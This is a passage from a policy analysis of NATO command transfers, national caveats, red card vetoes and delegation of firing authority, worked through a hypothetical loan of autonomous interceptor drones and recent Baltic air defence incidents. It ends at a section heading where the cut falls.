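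State A also has to keep some of this power because its engineers and the company in State D understand the code, and the air commander's staff do not. A commander who could alter the target recognition software would take on a technical responsibility that no degree of command was meant to include. It would be sensible for State A to decide what the software does and for the air commander to have a say in when it changes.

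State A could also decline to transfer anything, as nations currently do with their offensive cyber capabilities. They keep operational control, so NATO can only request cyber effects and coordinate them with its other activities. NATO acknowledges that this makes it harder for commanders to include those effects in their plans. This arrangement would suit an interceptor poorly, because a raid may be over before a request gets through two headquarters. It might work better for a system that needs days of preparation, such as a robotic vessel that lays sensors.

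### The American rule and a British comparison

President Bill Clinton set out the modern American rule in May 1994 in Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), a policy on United Nations peace operations. Under this rule, the President never gives up command of American forces but may, case by case, place some of them under the operational control of a foreign commander. According to the directive's public summary, American forces had already served under foreign operational control in both world wars and in NATO since its founding.

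The summary set unusually specific limits on the foreign commander, who could not change the mission, send the forces outside the area the President had agreed to, separate units, divide their supplies, discipline or promote anyone, or change a unit's internal organisation. American officers could still report to their own superiors. If they received an order they considered illegal or outside the agreed mandate, they would first try to settle the matter with the foreign commander and then refer it to Washington.

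American joint doctrine has kept the rule. Under Joint Publication 3-16, *Multinational Operations* (2019), the President decides case by case, considering factors such as the mission, the size of the force, the risk, the expected duration and the rules of engagement. The publication also keeps the procedure for referring disputed orders upwards. American forces in a multinational operation therefore always have both a national and a multinational chain of command.

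Between American commanders, "operational control" (OPCON) includes the authority to organise forces as well as to employ them, so it is closer to NATO's operational command than to NATO's operational control. An American planner who read "OPCON" in the national sense would assume that the air commander could split the swarm, while a colleague using NATO's definition would assume that the commander could not. Drafters should therefore state in the transfer letter which definition they are using.

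If the 20 interceptors were American, they could pass down NATO's chain of command to Ramstein without coming under a foreign officer, because both SACEUR and the head of Allied Air Command are American. The President's rule would start to matter if the air commander delegated control to a European deputy, or if SACEUR gave it to a European joint force commander. The United States would therefore want its letter to state how far down the chain the authority may go, and to whom.

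Britain is simpler to work with in this respect because it has adopted NATO's joint doctrine as its own. The Ministry of Defence leaves the allied text unchanged and puts British additions in marked boxes, which take precedence where terms or processes differ. Like the United States, Britain keeps full command, but British and NATO planners start with the same definition of operational control.

According to one of the British boxes, when a unit moves only temporarily, Britain may place it under another headquarters' administrative control for certain matters and leave the rest with its original headquarters. That arrangement is for British forces, since NATO commanders do not receive administrative control. But a transfer letter could divide authority over software in the same way, subject by subject, so that State A could hand over some of it and keep the rest.

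### Writing State A's letter

This does not need a new degree of command, because operational control already comes with limits of function, time or location, and a limit on a drone's autonomy is a limit of function. The transfer letter can list the permitted modes. In one mode, the drone might search by itself but wait for a person to approve each attack. In another, it might attack inside a marked area unless a person stops it. The letter should specify where each mode is allowed and which post may switch between them. NATO commanders could then tighten State A's limits but not loosen them.

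The letter should separate the drones' program from their mission data. The air commander's staff need to change patrol boundaries and safe corridors every day, and they should be able to do so without asking State A each time. State A should approve any change to the code that recognises targets, and the company should install the change only on State A's instruction. The air commander should choose when the drones come off patrol for the installation. If the drones come back with a version that the letter doesn't name, the air commander should be free to refuse them until someone has tested it.

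The letter should say separately who may order an abort, a landing, and cutting power in flight, because "shutdown" could mean any of these. Each authority should belong to a post that is staffed around the clock. State A's Chief of Air Staff would be a poor choice because that officer may be unreachable at night.

For the 20 interceptors, the main entries could look like this.

| Matter | Possible entry |
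|---|---|
| Degree | Operational control, as NATO defines it, to SACEUR, who may delegate it to the air commander but no further |
| Limits | Air defence of State B for 90 days |
| Start | When the drones are on the ground at State B's airfield and both sides have signed for them |
| Unit | Four groups of five, which nobody may divide without State A's consent |
| Autonomy | A person approves every attack over the city; other modes only over the sea |
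| Software | One named version; State A approves changes and the air commander sets the time |
| Abort | The console operator or the air commander's duty officer |
| Land | The air commander's duty officer or State A's duty officer |
| Switch off in flight | State A's duty officer, or the console operator if a drone threatens people and ignores an order to land |
| Return | 48 hours' notice, or at once for a safety fault, with the drones on the ground |

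If one drone turns towards the wrong aircraft during the raid, the air commander's duty officer can now order an abort without having to argue from a definition that the order is authorised. The official in State A can order all 20 drones to land through State A's duty officer, and can end the loan at once if the fault is real. The company can prepare its fix within the hour, but cannot install it until State A approves the change and the air commander releases the drones.

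State B gets almost nothing from this letter, although its citizens live under the flight path. It holds none of the five degrees of command over the drones, and State A and NATO can sign the letter without it. They might offer it coordinating authority, but under NATO's 2025 doctrine, that would let State B require the others to consult without letting it compel them to agree. If State B wants to be able to bring a drone down before it reaches the city, it should ask for its own entry in the "Land" row before letting the drones use its airfield.

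## Recording national caveats and the right of veto

State A's transfer letter would give the air commander operational control of the 20 interceptors. Governments that lend forces usually add national caveats, which limit where, how or for what purpose an allied commander may use those forces. State A has to express its caveats far more exactly for the interceptors than it would for a battalion, whose officers can remember a caveat, interpret it and occasionally ignore it. The only limits on a drone are those programmed into its software or applied by a person at a console.

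### Kinds of caveat

Geographic caveats limit where a force may go. In Afghanistan, where NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), most German troops could not leave the northern region without their defence minister's permission. *Comparing Caveats* (2011), by the political scientists Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald, reports that German teams training Afghan battalions therefore stayed behind when those battalions went to fight in the south.

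Functional caveats limit what a force may do. Until 2009, German troops could use lethal force only if an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire on attackers who had begun to withdraw. *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's book on Afghanistan, mentions contingents that could not operate at night, in snow or alongside certain partners, and others that could not divide a battalion into smaller groups. In air defence, one country may let its pilots shoot down an object based on a radar reading while another requires them to see it first, as Tidey explained in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response* (2025).

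Some caveats require commanders to call their capital. Canadian commanders in Kabul in 2004 sometimes waited 24 hours or more for an answer from Ottawa. In January 2002, American forces in Bosnia asked Washington whether to collect six terrorism suspects whom the Bosnian government was about to release. The answer took a couple of days, and protesters gathered outside the prison in the meantime. Saideman, who was working on the Pentagon's Joint Staff at the time, recalls in *NATO at War* that the delay was partly because officials did not want to disturb the defense secretary after seven in the evening.

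Undeclared caveats are the hardest to plan for. Countries normally notify their allies of written restrictions but are less open about unwritten ones. Units also adopt what officers call "soft caveats", holding back from some operations because they expect a political backlash at home. A commander may discover such a limit only when a contingent answers a request with "sorry, we can't do that", as ADM noted in *Rules of engagement* (2009).

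A government can get much the same result as a caveat by sending less capable equipment. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but delayed the ground spotters they needed and never authorised the helicopters to fight. State A could lend interceptors whose software has no fully automatic mode, so nobody could unlock that mode by mistake.

### The red card

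Governments write caveats for the situations they foresee and rely on a national representative, the red card holder, for the rest. Under paragraph 2.13 of NATO's air doctrine, AJP-3.3, the red card holder should accompany any transfer of forces and may veto missions or tasks in accordance with national caveats.

Because NATO wrote "should", State A could lend the drones without sending a representative. The veto applies to missions and tasks, and the paragraph does not mention individual attacks or switching a drone off. On a strict reading, the representative may refuse only what a caveat already forbids. The veto has been broader in practice, and *NATO at War* describes national commanders who can refuse orders they consider illegal, contrary to their country's interests or excessively reckless. State A and the air commander should agree in writing whether the representative has the narrow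 veto or the broader one.

The senior officer of a contingent usually holds the red card, but pilots usually have similar authority because they are the last people who can judge whether a strike would break their country's rules. In 2011, British crews over Libya called off bombing missions because civilians were in the area. A country that sends a crewed squadron can therefore veto a strike both at headquarters and from the cockpit. State A's interceptors have no pilots, so unless State A puts its own people at the consoles, it loses the second veto without anyone deciding to remove it.

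### A refusal at Pristina

The best-known use of the red card came at the end of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 12 June 1999, Russian troops moved to take control of Pristina airport before NATO's forces had set up there. General Wesley Clark, then SACEUR, feared that Russia would claim a sector of Kosovo. He ordered the leading British troops to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements.

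James Blunt, who led those troops, questioned the order. Lieutenant General Sir Mike Jackson, the British commander of NATO's ground force, backed him, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark appealed without success to Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces. In his memoir, Clark accepted that Jackson had remained under British authority while serving under him, and that nations could override orders at any time.

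Jackson relied on his own judgement, not on a restriction written in advance. He could do so because the order had to pass through him and the dispute moved slowly enough for telephone calls to London. If Clark had been able to send robotic vehicles straight to the runway, they might have arrived before any British officer had heard of the order. State A cannot program a drone to recognise the start of a world war, so its only option is to place an officer at a point that every unusual task has to pass through.

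### Why some governments restrict more than others

Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers for *Comparing Caveats*, more than 30 of them Canadian. The full book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, draws on more than 250 interviews. Most interviewees for the article spoke anonymously, and many countries keep their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot check every restriction. The article also leaves out special forces, which some governments may have used because these forces had fewer restrictions.

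NATO commanders in Afghanistan faced between 50 and 80 known caveats, a range that Saideman and Auerswald took from remarks by two senior NATO officers in 2006 and 2008. Nobody knows how many unwritten ones there were. Two remarks are too few to show a trend, and a raw count gives a ban on night flying the same weight as a ban on leaving the base. The histories of individual countries are better evidence of change over time.

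Saideman and Auerswald explain differences in national caveats mainly by type of government. In a coalition government, several parties have to agree before troops can go, so the least enthusiastic party can demand caveats. These tend to last because several parties must also agree to remove them. A president or the leader of a single-party government can decide alone, so the outcome depends more on that person. Leaders who care most about whether the mission succeeds impose few caveats, while those who worry more about how their troops behave impose many.

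One study compared the 16 countries that had more than 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009. It classed eight as coalition governments and rated the caveats of four of these as tight, three as medium and only Denmark's as loose. Caveats varied much more among the other eight. Britain, Poland and the United States had loose caveats, Spain and Romania had tight ones, Australia's were medium, and Canada's and France's moved from medium to loose.

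The pattern holds, but Turkey is a questionable inclusion among the eight coalition countries. The study covers 2003 to 2009, and it reports that a single party had a majority in Turkey after 2002. Without Turkey, six of seven coalition governments imposed medium or tight caveats, which still supports the theory. The part about individual leaders is weaker, because the same interviews were used to develop it and to classify the leaders.

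Canada's experience in Afghanistan shows how much one person can affect national caveats. General Rick Hillier commanded all of ISAF in 2004 but had little influence over his own country's troops there. A Canadian colonel controlled them under strict caveats, and Hillier had to call Ottawa to override the colonel. Hillier took to calling his compatriots "CAN'T BATs", a play on CANBAT, NATO's usual abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. Soon after he became Canada's chief of defence in 2005, Canadian commanders in Afghanistan had wide freedom to act first and explain afterwards. France loosened its caveats after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007.

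An allied planner can use this evidence before State A has written its caveats. If State A has a coalition government, the planner should expect more caveats and should not count on removing them during a crisis. States may also change their caveats with little publicity. Germany relaxed its limits on some offensive operations in April 2009, and members of the parliamentary defence committee learned of it in July. A drone with an old copy of the rules would have continued to apply the old limit.

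### What caveats buy and what they cost

One argument for caveats is that they help governments win consent for a mission. The German parliament must approve each deployment and revisit it every year, and governments write the terms to win as many votes as possible. NATO also decides by consensus, so if every ally had to take part fully in every operation, reluctant members would block most operations at the start. Caveats let them agree to the mission and contribute something. Sean Maloney, a historian who observed ISAF in 2004, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that caveats had been a huge problem there but also a completely legitimate form of national control, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

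Removing a caveat doesn't remove the disagreement behind it. Saideman (2009) argued in a policy brief that caveats represent profound differences between allies over the use of force. An ally that cannot limit how its drones are used might decide not to lend them.

Caveats can put allied troops in serious danger. In the spring of 2006, a crowd attacked and outgunned a small Norwegian team in the Afghan city of Meymana. Caveats prevented nearby NATO contingents, chiefly the Germans, from leaving their own areas to help. British troops eventually arrived from elsewhere. An American general told Auerswald and Saideman that "it was a near thing". German officials said in later interviews that NATO commanders had never asked German troops to help an ally, and that the minister could have approved such a request. Allied officers disagreed. Even if the German account is right, the caveat did harm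 if it had led commanders to stop asking.

Forces lose time when they have to ask their capitals for permission. Several Canadian officers said that after a mass prison break in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation because the team needed permission from Paris.

Critics also say that caveats spread danger unequally. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action, or about 4.9 for every 100 in its contingent at that time. Germany had lost 29, or about 0.7 for every 100. But caveats explain only part of the gaps. Spain, with tight caveats, lost 2.2 soldiers per 100, while Poland, with loose ones, lost 0.8. Losses also depended on where a contingent served, and NATO's troop figures were inexact.

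General John Craddock, SACEUR until mid-2009, worried most about the cumulative effect of caveats. He said that each one seems reasonable, but together they "start to sink the ship" (Associated Press, *In war-by-coalition, allies can be ‘first enemy’*, 2009). In *Unity of Command in Afghanistan* (2008), Colonel Ian Hope, who had led a Canadian battle group in Kandahar, argues more broadly for putting all forces in a theatre under one commander. He acknowledges, however, that American forces served under caveats in France in 1918, and that SACEUR accepted caveats in the Balkans to keep the allies' political support. These cases suggest that a single commander can work with caveats, provided they are known.

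NATO leaders discussed reducing caveats at Riga in 2006, with little result, and returned to the subject in October 2025, after Russian drones and aircraft had entered allied airspace. Secretary General Mark Rutte said that caveats were "holding us back", although NATO officials said they had caused no problem when nearly 20 drones crossed into Poland that September. In Politico's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu made the more modest request that SACEUR have greater clarity about the limits. National caveats can still apply to jets in the Baltic air defence mission that allies agreed in July 2026. The Estonian Foreign Ministry announced the mission in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026), and Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes it in more detail.

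Drones change this balance somewhat. Rafael Loss, a defence analyst whom Tidey interviewed, said governments keep caveats because their citizens may die or kill in NATO's name. Nobody from State A would die in an interceptor drone, which weakens the first reason, but the drone might still kill someone. A restrictive caveat would also endanger different people, since the risk in Meymana fell on allied soldiers, while in State B it would fall on people living under the gap that a restricted drone leaves in the defence.

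### Putting a caveat into a machine

Engineers have three basic tools. A geographic limit, or geofence, is a boundary in the navigation software that the drone may not cross. A locked mode is a behavior, such as attacking without human approval, that the drone cannot use until someone with the right credentials unlocks it. A weapons inhibit blocks the signal that arms or fires the weapon. For interceptors that destroy their targets by colliding with them, the inhibit must also block the final approach.

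| Caveat | Form in the machine | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area | Geographic limit | Deciding whether the rule covers the drone, its target or falling debris |
| No attack without approval | Locked mode | Approving each attack |
| Surveillance only | Weapons inhibit | Deciding when to lift it |
| No flights at night | Time lock | Very little |
| No work with a named partner | A filter that rejects that partner's radar tracks | Checking data that several partners have combined |
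| Attack only if a threat is imminent | Thresholds for distance, heading and speed | Judging unusual cases |
| Call the capital first | A hold, with a time limit and a default answer | The whole decision |
| Avoid excessive risk | None that is reliable | The whole decision |

Even the geographic limit requires a calculation. Suppose an interceptor flies at 70 metres per second, needs four seconds to turn back and has a position error of up to 100 metres. It could travel up to 280 metres after it begins to turn, so the software boundary should be at least 380 metres inside the legal one. The margin should be larger to allow for wind, and for debris if the caveat covers it.

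The limit must also hold when the drone's systems fail. Under NATO's air doctrine, planners need detailed procedures for a drone that loses its communications or position data, or that receives manipulated versions of either. If an enemy falsifies its position data, a drone can cross a border while its software shows it still inside. State A therefore has to decide, for each caveat, what the drone does when its software can no longer determine whether it is complying.

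Caveats that depend on political judgement are hard to encode. Canada's instructions for Kabul in December 2003 required approval from national headquarters if troops might face "a higher degree of risk". An officer can discuss what that means with a colleague in Ottawa, but a programmer would have to replace it with a fixed number, such as a maximum count of hostile drones in the area, which would sometimes be wrong. Soft caveats are even harder to encode because they may change with each day's news.

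"Imminent" is harder to classify. A programmer can define it as a hostile drone less than three kilometres from a protected site and heading towards it. That definition is testable and fast to apply, but it is an interpretation of the caveat, so State A's lawyers should approve it as they would any other. Otherwise, an engineer at the company in State D may end up deciding what "imminent" means, which State A's parliament thought it had already settled.

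Encoding a caveat also prevents officers from disregarding it, as they have sometimes done. Colonel Roger Housen, who led Belgium's contingent in Kabul in 2003 and 2004, had to collect heavy weapons in the dangerous Panjshir Valley. Belgian caveats barred him from taking his own soldiers there, no ally would provide guards, and his defence minister refused an exception. He took the soldiers anyway, knowing that Brussels could not find out unless someone died. A geofence would have stopped him. A parliament may welcome that, but it also means that officers cannot limit the harm from a badly written caveat by working around it.

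State A could hide a caveat in a drone's code. When an ally's officer refuses a task, the refusal at least reveals that a limit exists. If a drone does not attack a certain kind of target and displays no explanation, it looks broken, and the air commander's staff might spend hours searching for a fault. State A could reasonably keep the reason for a caveat secret, but the console needs to show the operator that a national limit has blocked the action.

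### Rules that allied machines can read

Computer scientists have long worked on rules that devices with different owners can check automatically. One established standard, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), comes from civilian computing, where organisations use it to control who may open which data. A program that checks a request against XACML rules returns "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate". It returns "indeterminate" when it cannot finish the check, for example because information is missing.

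That fourth answer, for missing information, would be useful for caveats. A simple on-off lock treats a missing fact as either permission or refusal, and the programmer may have chosen one without noticing. With a separate answer, State A can decide case by case what the drone should do. For example, the drone might keep patrolling if it cannot confirm the time, but break off an attack if it cannot confirm its position.

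The International Technology Alliance, a research programme funded by the American and British militaries, went further with what its researchers called generative policies. People set broad limits, and each device works out its own detailed rules within them, which helps when partners join or leave a coalition faster than staff can rewrite the rules. The idea suits sensors and data sharing better than weapons. If an interceptor drone derives its own rule, State A's parliament has approved the broad limit but never seen the rule that determines whether the drone attacks. For a small number of politically sensitive caveats, fixed rules that a lawyer can read seem better.

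### A veto before launch or before impact

A red card holder can act when headquarters assigns a task or when a drone is about to attack, but has much more time in the first case. An air tasking order normally covers 24 hours, and staff prepare several future orders at once. State A's representative can read the draft, compare it with the caveats, telephone home and ask for a change before anyone launches a drone.

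An attack leaves far less time. If an interceptor detects a target six kilometres away and they close at 100 metres per second, they meet in one minute. In that minute the representative has to notice the attack, understand it, decide and tell the operator. One representative could perhaps do this for one drone, but not for 20 drones during a raid.

A veto at tasking does not cover later changes, however, and mission commanders may have the power to redirect drones in flight. NATO's air doctrine requires them to tell the air headquarters when they do so, but does not require them to tell the red card holder. State A might approve a patrol over the sea and learn only afterwards that the drones were sent over the city.

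The red card holder could review planned tasks and receive an automatic alert when anyone redirects a drone to a new area or a new kind of target. Encoded limits would apply in the final seconds before engagement. State A would keep a personal veto at engagement only for rare cases, such as a target that might have people aboard, and would have to staff that post around the clock.

They also need to settle whether an attack may go ahead if the red card holder does not respond. A broken telephone removes the veto if attacks proceed unless the holder objects, but it prevents any defence if they require the holder's approval. After launch, a veto has no effect unless someone gives an abort order. The transfer letter allows only the console operator or the air commander's duty officer to give that order, so it should also require them to do so when the red card holder objects.

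### Signs that a caveat has been lost

Before a caveat from State A's parliament reaches the drone, officials write it, the allied staff record it, planners include it in the mission orders, and someone enters it as data. Planners normally put drone missions into the air tasking order, the airspace control order and a set of special instructions. The tasking order usually omits light interceptors, so a caveat recorded only there may never reach them.

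An assessor should be suspicious in any of these cases:

- State A notified nine caveats, but the drone's mission file has seven limits and nobody can explain the difference.
- The boundary in the software follows the legal line exactly, with no margin for turning or for position errors.
- A caveat exists only as a sentence in the special instructions, and each shift of operators interprets it differently.
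- The mission file is older than State A's latest parliamentary mandate.
- An update from the company in State D has returned some settings to their defaults.
- The console shows that a drone has refused a task but not that a caveat was the reason.
- Staff at headquarters cannot say who entered a limit or who may lift it.

The most direct check is to give the drone a forbidden task in a simulator and see whether it rejects it. Testers should repeat this with false position data, with no link, and after every software update. They should also try a task that is only just permitted, since blocking a permitted task during a raid can be as dangerous as allowing a forbidden one.

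### Two caveats for State A

State A's government is worried about two things. An interceptor might stray across State B's eastern border into a country outside NATO, or it might hit an aircraft with people in it. The border caveat could read:

> State A's interceptors will not fly or attack a target within five kilometres of State B's eastern border. The navigation software will enforce this limit with a further margin of 500 metres. An interceptor that loses reliable position data will break off any attack and follow the recovery procedure in its flight plan. Only State A's duty officer may lift the limit, in writing and for a stated period. The caveat ends when the transfer of authority ends.

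Nearly all of this can be programmed into the machine, because the rule depends on location and the government has already made the political judgement by setting the distance at five kilometres. The air commander knows exactly which strip the drones cannot defend and can put another system there.

The caveat on crewed aircraft needs a person:

> State A's interceptor drones will not attack an aircraft that may have people aboard unless State A's red card holder approves the attack. The software will treat a target as possibly crewed if its wingspan exceeds three metres or if the software cannot classify it. If no approval arrives within 15 seconds, the interceptor will break off and return to its patrol. The console will show that a national caveat stopped the attack.

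A three-metre threshold is a crude way to judge whether an aircraft has people aboard. Some hostile drones are larger than that, and each one would need a decision within 15 seconds while it flew towards the city. State A could raise the threshold and accept more danger to light aircraft, or keep it and station enough red card holders beside the consoles. State B may have a conflicting rule, in which case the parties would also have to agree which rule prevails.

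In the raid, the drone that turned towards the wrong aircraft would now stop and request instructions, and would break off if nobody answered. The caveat would fail if State C's radar labelled a small passenger plane as a drone with a two-metre wingspan and the interceptor's software accepted the label. State A should therefore require the interceptor to check the target's size with its own sensors before attacking, and include false radar labels in the simulator tests.

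## Delegating the decision to fire in air and missile defence

Under State A's transfer letter, the air commander can send the interceptors on patrol and call them off a target. The letter also requires a person to approve every attack over the city, but it does not specify which post holds this engagement authority, the right to decide to fire a weapon at a particular target. Air defenders usually receive this authority before a raid, because there may be no time to ask for it once a drone appears on radar.

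### A budget in seconds

Suppose State C's radar detects a hostile drone 12 kilometres from a power station, flying straight towards the station at 185 km/h. At that speed, about 51 metres per second, it will arrive in about 233 seconds. State A wants to destroy it at least 3 kilometres out so that the debris misses the station. Its interceptors are based beside the station and fly at 70 metres per second. These figures and the times in the table are illustrative.

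| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The hostile drone flies from 12 km to the 3 km line | 175 |
| Operators identify it | minus 60 |
| The crew launch an interceptor | minus 15 |
| The interceptor flies 3 km | minus 43 |
| Time left for the decision to fire | 57 |

There is not enough time to call a capital. If it takes 30 seconds to reach the duty officer, 60 to explain the situation, 60 for the officer to decide and 20 to pass the answer back, the call lasts 170 seconds, about triple the time available.

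The result depends heavily on the detection range. With the same assumptions, there would be just enough time for the call if the radar detected the drone about 18 kilometres away, and almost four minutes to spare at 30 kilometres. A government that insists on approving each shot could therefore buy better radar instead of delegating. But low-flying drones can stay hidden behind hills or below the horizon, so nobody can guarantee detection at 18 kilometres every time.

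State A could also launch an interceptor drone before anyone has decided to attack, since the drone, unlike most missiles, can turn round and land. If it waits at the 3-kilometre line and needs 10 seconds for its final run, the time for the decision rises from 57 to 105 seconds. That is still too short for the call, but much better for an officer on the spot.

A raid makes the problem worse. If each approval takes 15 seconds, one person can approve firing at three drones in 57 seconds, so it would take seven people to approve firing at 20 drones arriving together.

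### Passing the authority down

For a NATO mission, the North Atlantic Council sets the rules of engagement unanimously and SACEUR carries them out. *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes* (Jozwiak, 2025) explains that each mission has its own rules and that all of them are secret. Some states that lend weapons add a caveat requiring a call to their capital. In Jozwiak's hypothetical example, Italian jets may need approval from Rome before they shoot down drones over Poland. Depending on the arrangement, that approval could come from a military chief, the defence minister or the prime minister. Other states let SACEUR or SACEUR's subordinates decide.

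During a raid, commanders can tighten or loosen crews' authority to fire with three standard orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

The last order would conflict with State A's caveat on crewed aircraft, under which the software treats any target it cannot classify as possibly crewed. If the air commander declared "weapons free", State A's drones would still break off from unidentified targets unless the red card holder approved the attack. The air commander's staff need to know this beforehand so that they do not count on the 20 interceptors to attack unidentified targets without that approval.

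### From Poland to Ankara

NATO recently moved this authority, at least partly in public. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other allies have taken turns to guard their airspace since 2004. The mission was called Baltic Air Policing, and its jets mostly identified and escorted Russian military aircraft. The Estonian World opinion piece *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets* describes the old rules as escalating from radio calls to visual identification, signals and escort. Pilots could use force only in self-defence or with explicit political authority.

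Two incidents in September 2025 tested these arrangements. On 10 September, Russian drones entered Poland, and Dutch F-35s shot down several. General Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, later told a US Senate committee that the Dutch jets were operating under NATO command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026). Nine days later, three Russian MiG-31s spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets escorted them out without firing.

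The different outcomes do not prove that the rules differed. NATO officials told Jozwiak that clearance to fire is much easier to get for a drone than for a crewed jet, and that the MiGs had posed no direct threat. Oana Lungescu, the former NATO spokesperson, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that SACEUR already had broad authorities under the defence plans NATO activated on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She added that not every country interprets the rules of engagement as expansively as Poland.

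Baltic governments wanted the mission to formally include the wider powers. By the end of September 2025, Lithuania's national security adviser expected the mission to gain authority within months to act against hostile aircraft, LRT reported in *Lithuania expects expanded powers for NATO air mission amid Russian threats* (2025). In March 2026, Grynkewich told the senators that NATO was also rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades.

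The mission then opened fire before its mandate had changed. On 19 May 2026, a Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia. On 8 June, a French Rafale shot down another near the Latvian village of Berzgale, about 30 kilometres from the Russian border. Both drones were probably Ukrainian, and Ukraine blames Russian jamming for pushing its drones off course. Latvia's defence minister told reporters that NATO command had taken the final decision on the second shootdown (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*).

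Four days after that shot, Politico reported on a proposal to widen SACEUR's powers. According to the summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones*, Grynkewich would be able to move air defence weapons around the Alliance and set their alert levels without seeking formal approval from member states. The proposal would also link missile defence systems more closely with the fighter patrols.

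At the Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July, allies agreed to turn Baltic Air Policing into an air defence mission. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said pilots would have a wider mandate, including destroying "objects that pose a threat", Sytas reported. The new mission formally replaced the old one on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. Turkish F-16s had just arrived at Ämari in Estonia, and Italian Eurofighters at Šiauliai in Lithuania.

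### What moved to SACEUR

Allies have not published the new rules. Nearly everything known about them comes from ministers and presidents, who had reasons to present the summit as a success. Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister, said the main difference was the authority given to SACEUR and to the pilots, but he could not give details. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) quotes him and reports that allies no longer need political consultations before shooting down a drone that enters NATO airspace.

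Grosswald, a defence newsletter, traces the new chain from SACEUR through the air operations centre at Uedem in Germany to the cockpit. It also quotes Pevkur making a more sweeping claim, that once someone has identified a threat and cleared the risk to people below, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button", though he made an exception for national caveats.

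| Matter | Who decides since 1 August 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a threatening drone over the Baltic states | SACEUR, who delegates to the pilot | Ministers' statements; the rules are secret |
| Political consultation before such a shot | No longer needed | Press reports from the summit |
| Firing at a crewed Russian jet | Not publicly known | Nausėda's word "objects" could include one |
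| Moving air defence weapons and setting alert levels | SACEUR, if allies adopted the June proposal in full | Unnamed officials, before the summit |
| The mission's rules of engagement | The North Atlantic Council | NATO's normal practice |
| Caveats on a nation's own jets | That nation | Pevkur's statement |
| Full command, and whether to send jets at all | The nation that owns them | NATO doctrine |

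Grosswald's account, in which engagement authority moved from capitals to SACEUR, is probably broadly right but too simple. NATO command had already taken the final decision over Latvia in June, under the old mission, and some states had let SACEUR decide before 2026. The July agreement may have changed little for those states, but it could have changed a great deal for a country that required a minister's approval. The safest reading is that allies made delegation to SACEUR the default, where it had previously depended on each contributor, and left contributors free to opt out.

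State A cannot assume that the new rule applies to its drones. Its government can still attach a caveat if it wants to keep the decision to fire. If it wants the air commander to make that decision, it should put that in writing too.

### The first months of the new mission

NATO jets shot down a drone over Latvia on 14 August, and the Alliance opened an investigation, according to CNA's *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). A month later, an Italian jet destroyed the first drone shot down over Lithuania. The Lithuanian military detected the drone at around midnight on 15 September, and the jet shot it down at about 12:20, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026). It fell in a remote rural area.

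The Italian pilot probably needed standing authority because a drone can be safe to shoot down for only part of its flight. At 185 km/h, it crosses five kilometres of empty farmland in about 97 seconds. A pilot who already has permission can fire in that time, but one who has to ask may not get an answer until the drone is over the next town. The time budget for the power station does not explain the need for standing authority, because twenty minutes is long enough to call Rome.

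The new authority was not enough to bring down a drone over Lithuania on 11 November. Jets identified it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but held their fire because it was over an urban area. They later attacked twice and failed both times, and searchers found fragments of one missile in the Biržai district, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Nothing in the account suggests that a capital caused the delay. The obstacles were the risk to people on the ground and a missile that missed, neither of which can be removed by delegating the decision to fire.

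Later that month, on 27 November, a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia. NATO jets took off, and Latvia launched its own interceptor drone. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the interceptor returned to its launch site and that the Latvian military could not tell where the intruding drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed. The article does not explain how Latvia and NATO kept their aircraft apart. But the incident shows that SACEUR's authority over the mission's jets does not stop a country from launching its own interceptors over its territory, so the two sides need a way to agree who attacks which target.

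### Crewed jets and autonomous interceptors

All the NATO aircraft that fired in these incidents had pilots. The July change therefore delegates authority to a trained officer who can look at the target and the ground and decide to wait, as apparently happened over Kaunas.

An interceptor drone has no pilot on board to make the final decision to fire. If that decision is delegated to the operator at the console, the operator has to do the pilot's job from a screen, perhaps for several drones at once. If State A and the air commander delegate it to the software, they have made a decision that no minister announced in Ankara. Pevkur set two conditions for firing, an identified threat and an acceptable risk to people below. For an autonomous attack, engineers would have to encode both, and State A's lawyers would have to approve the thresholds, as with a caveat on imminent threats.

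Supporters of more automation can point out that a console operator with 57 seconds and eight targets will either approve some attacks without checking them properly or let some drones through. Software could check each target against a map of built-up areas much faster. This is a good argument for giving the software the power to hold fire, because a mistaken hold leaves other defences time to act. It is a weaker argument for letting the software start an attack, especially where light aircraft and rescue helicopters fly in the same airspace as hostile drones.

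State A can still copy the Baltic chain for its interceptors, provided it names the person at the end who uses the authority.

### Ballistic missiles and advance authorisation

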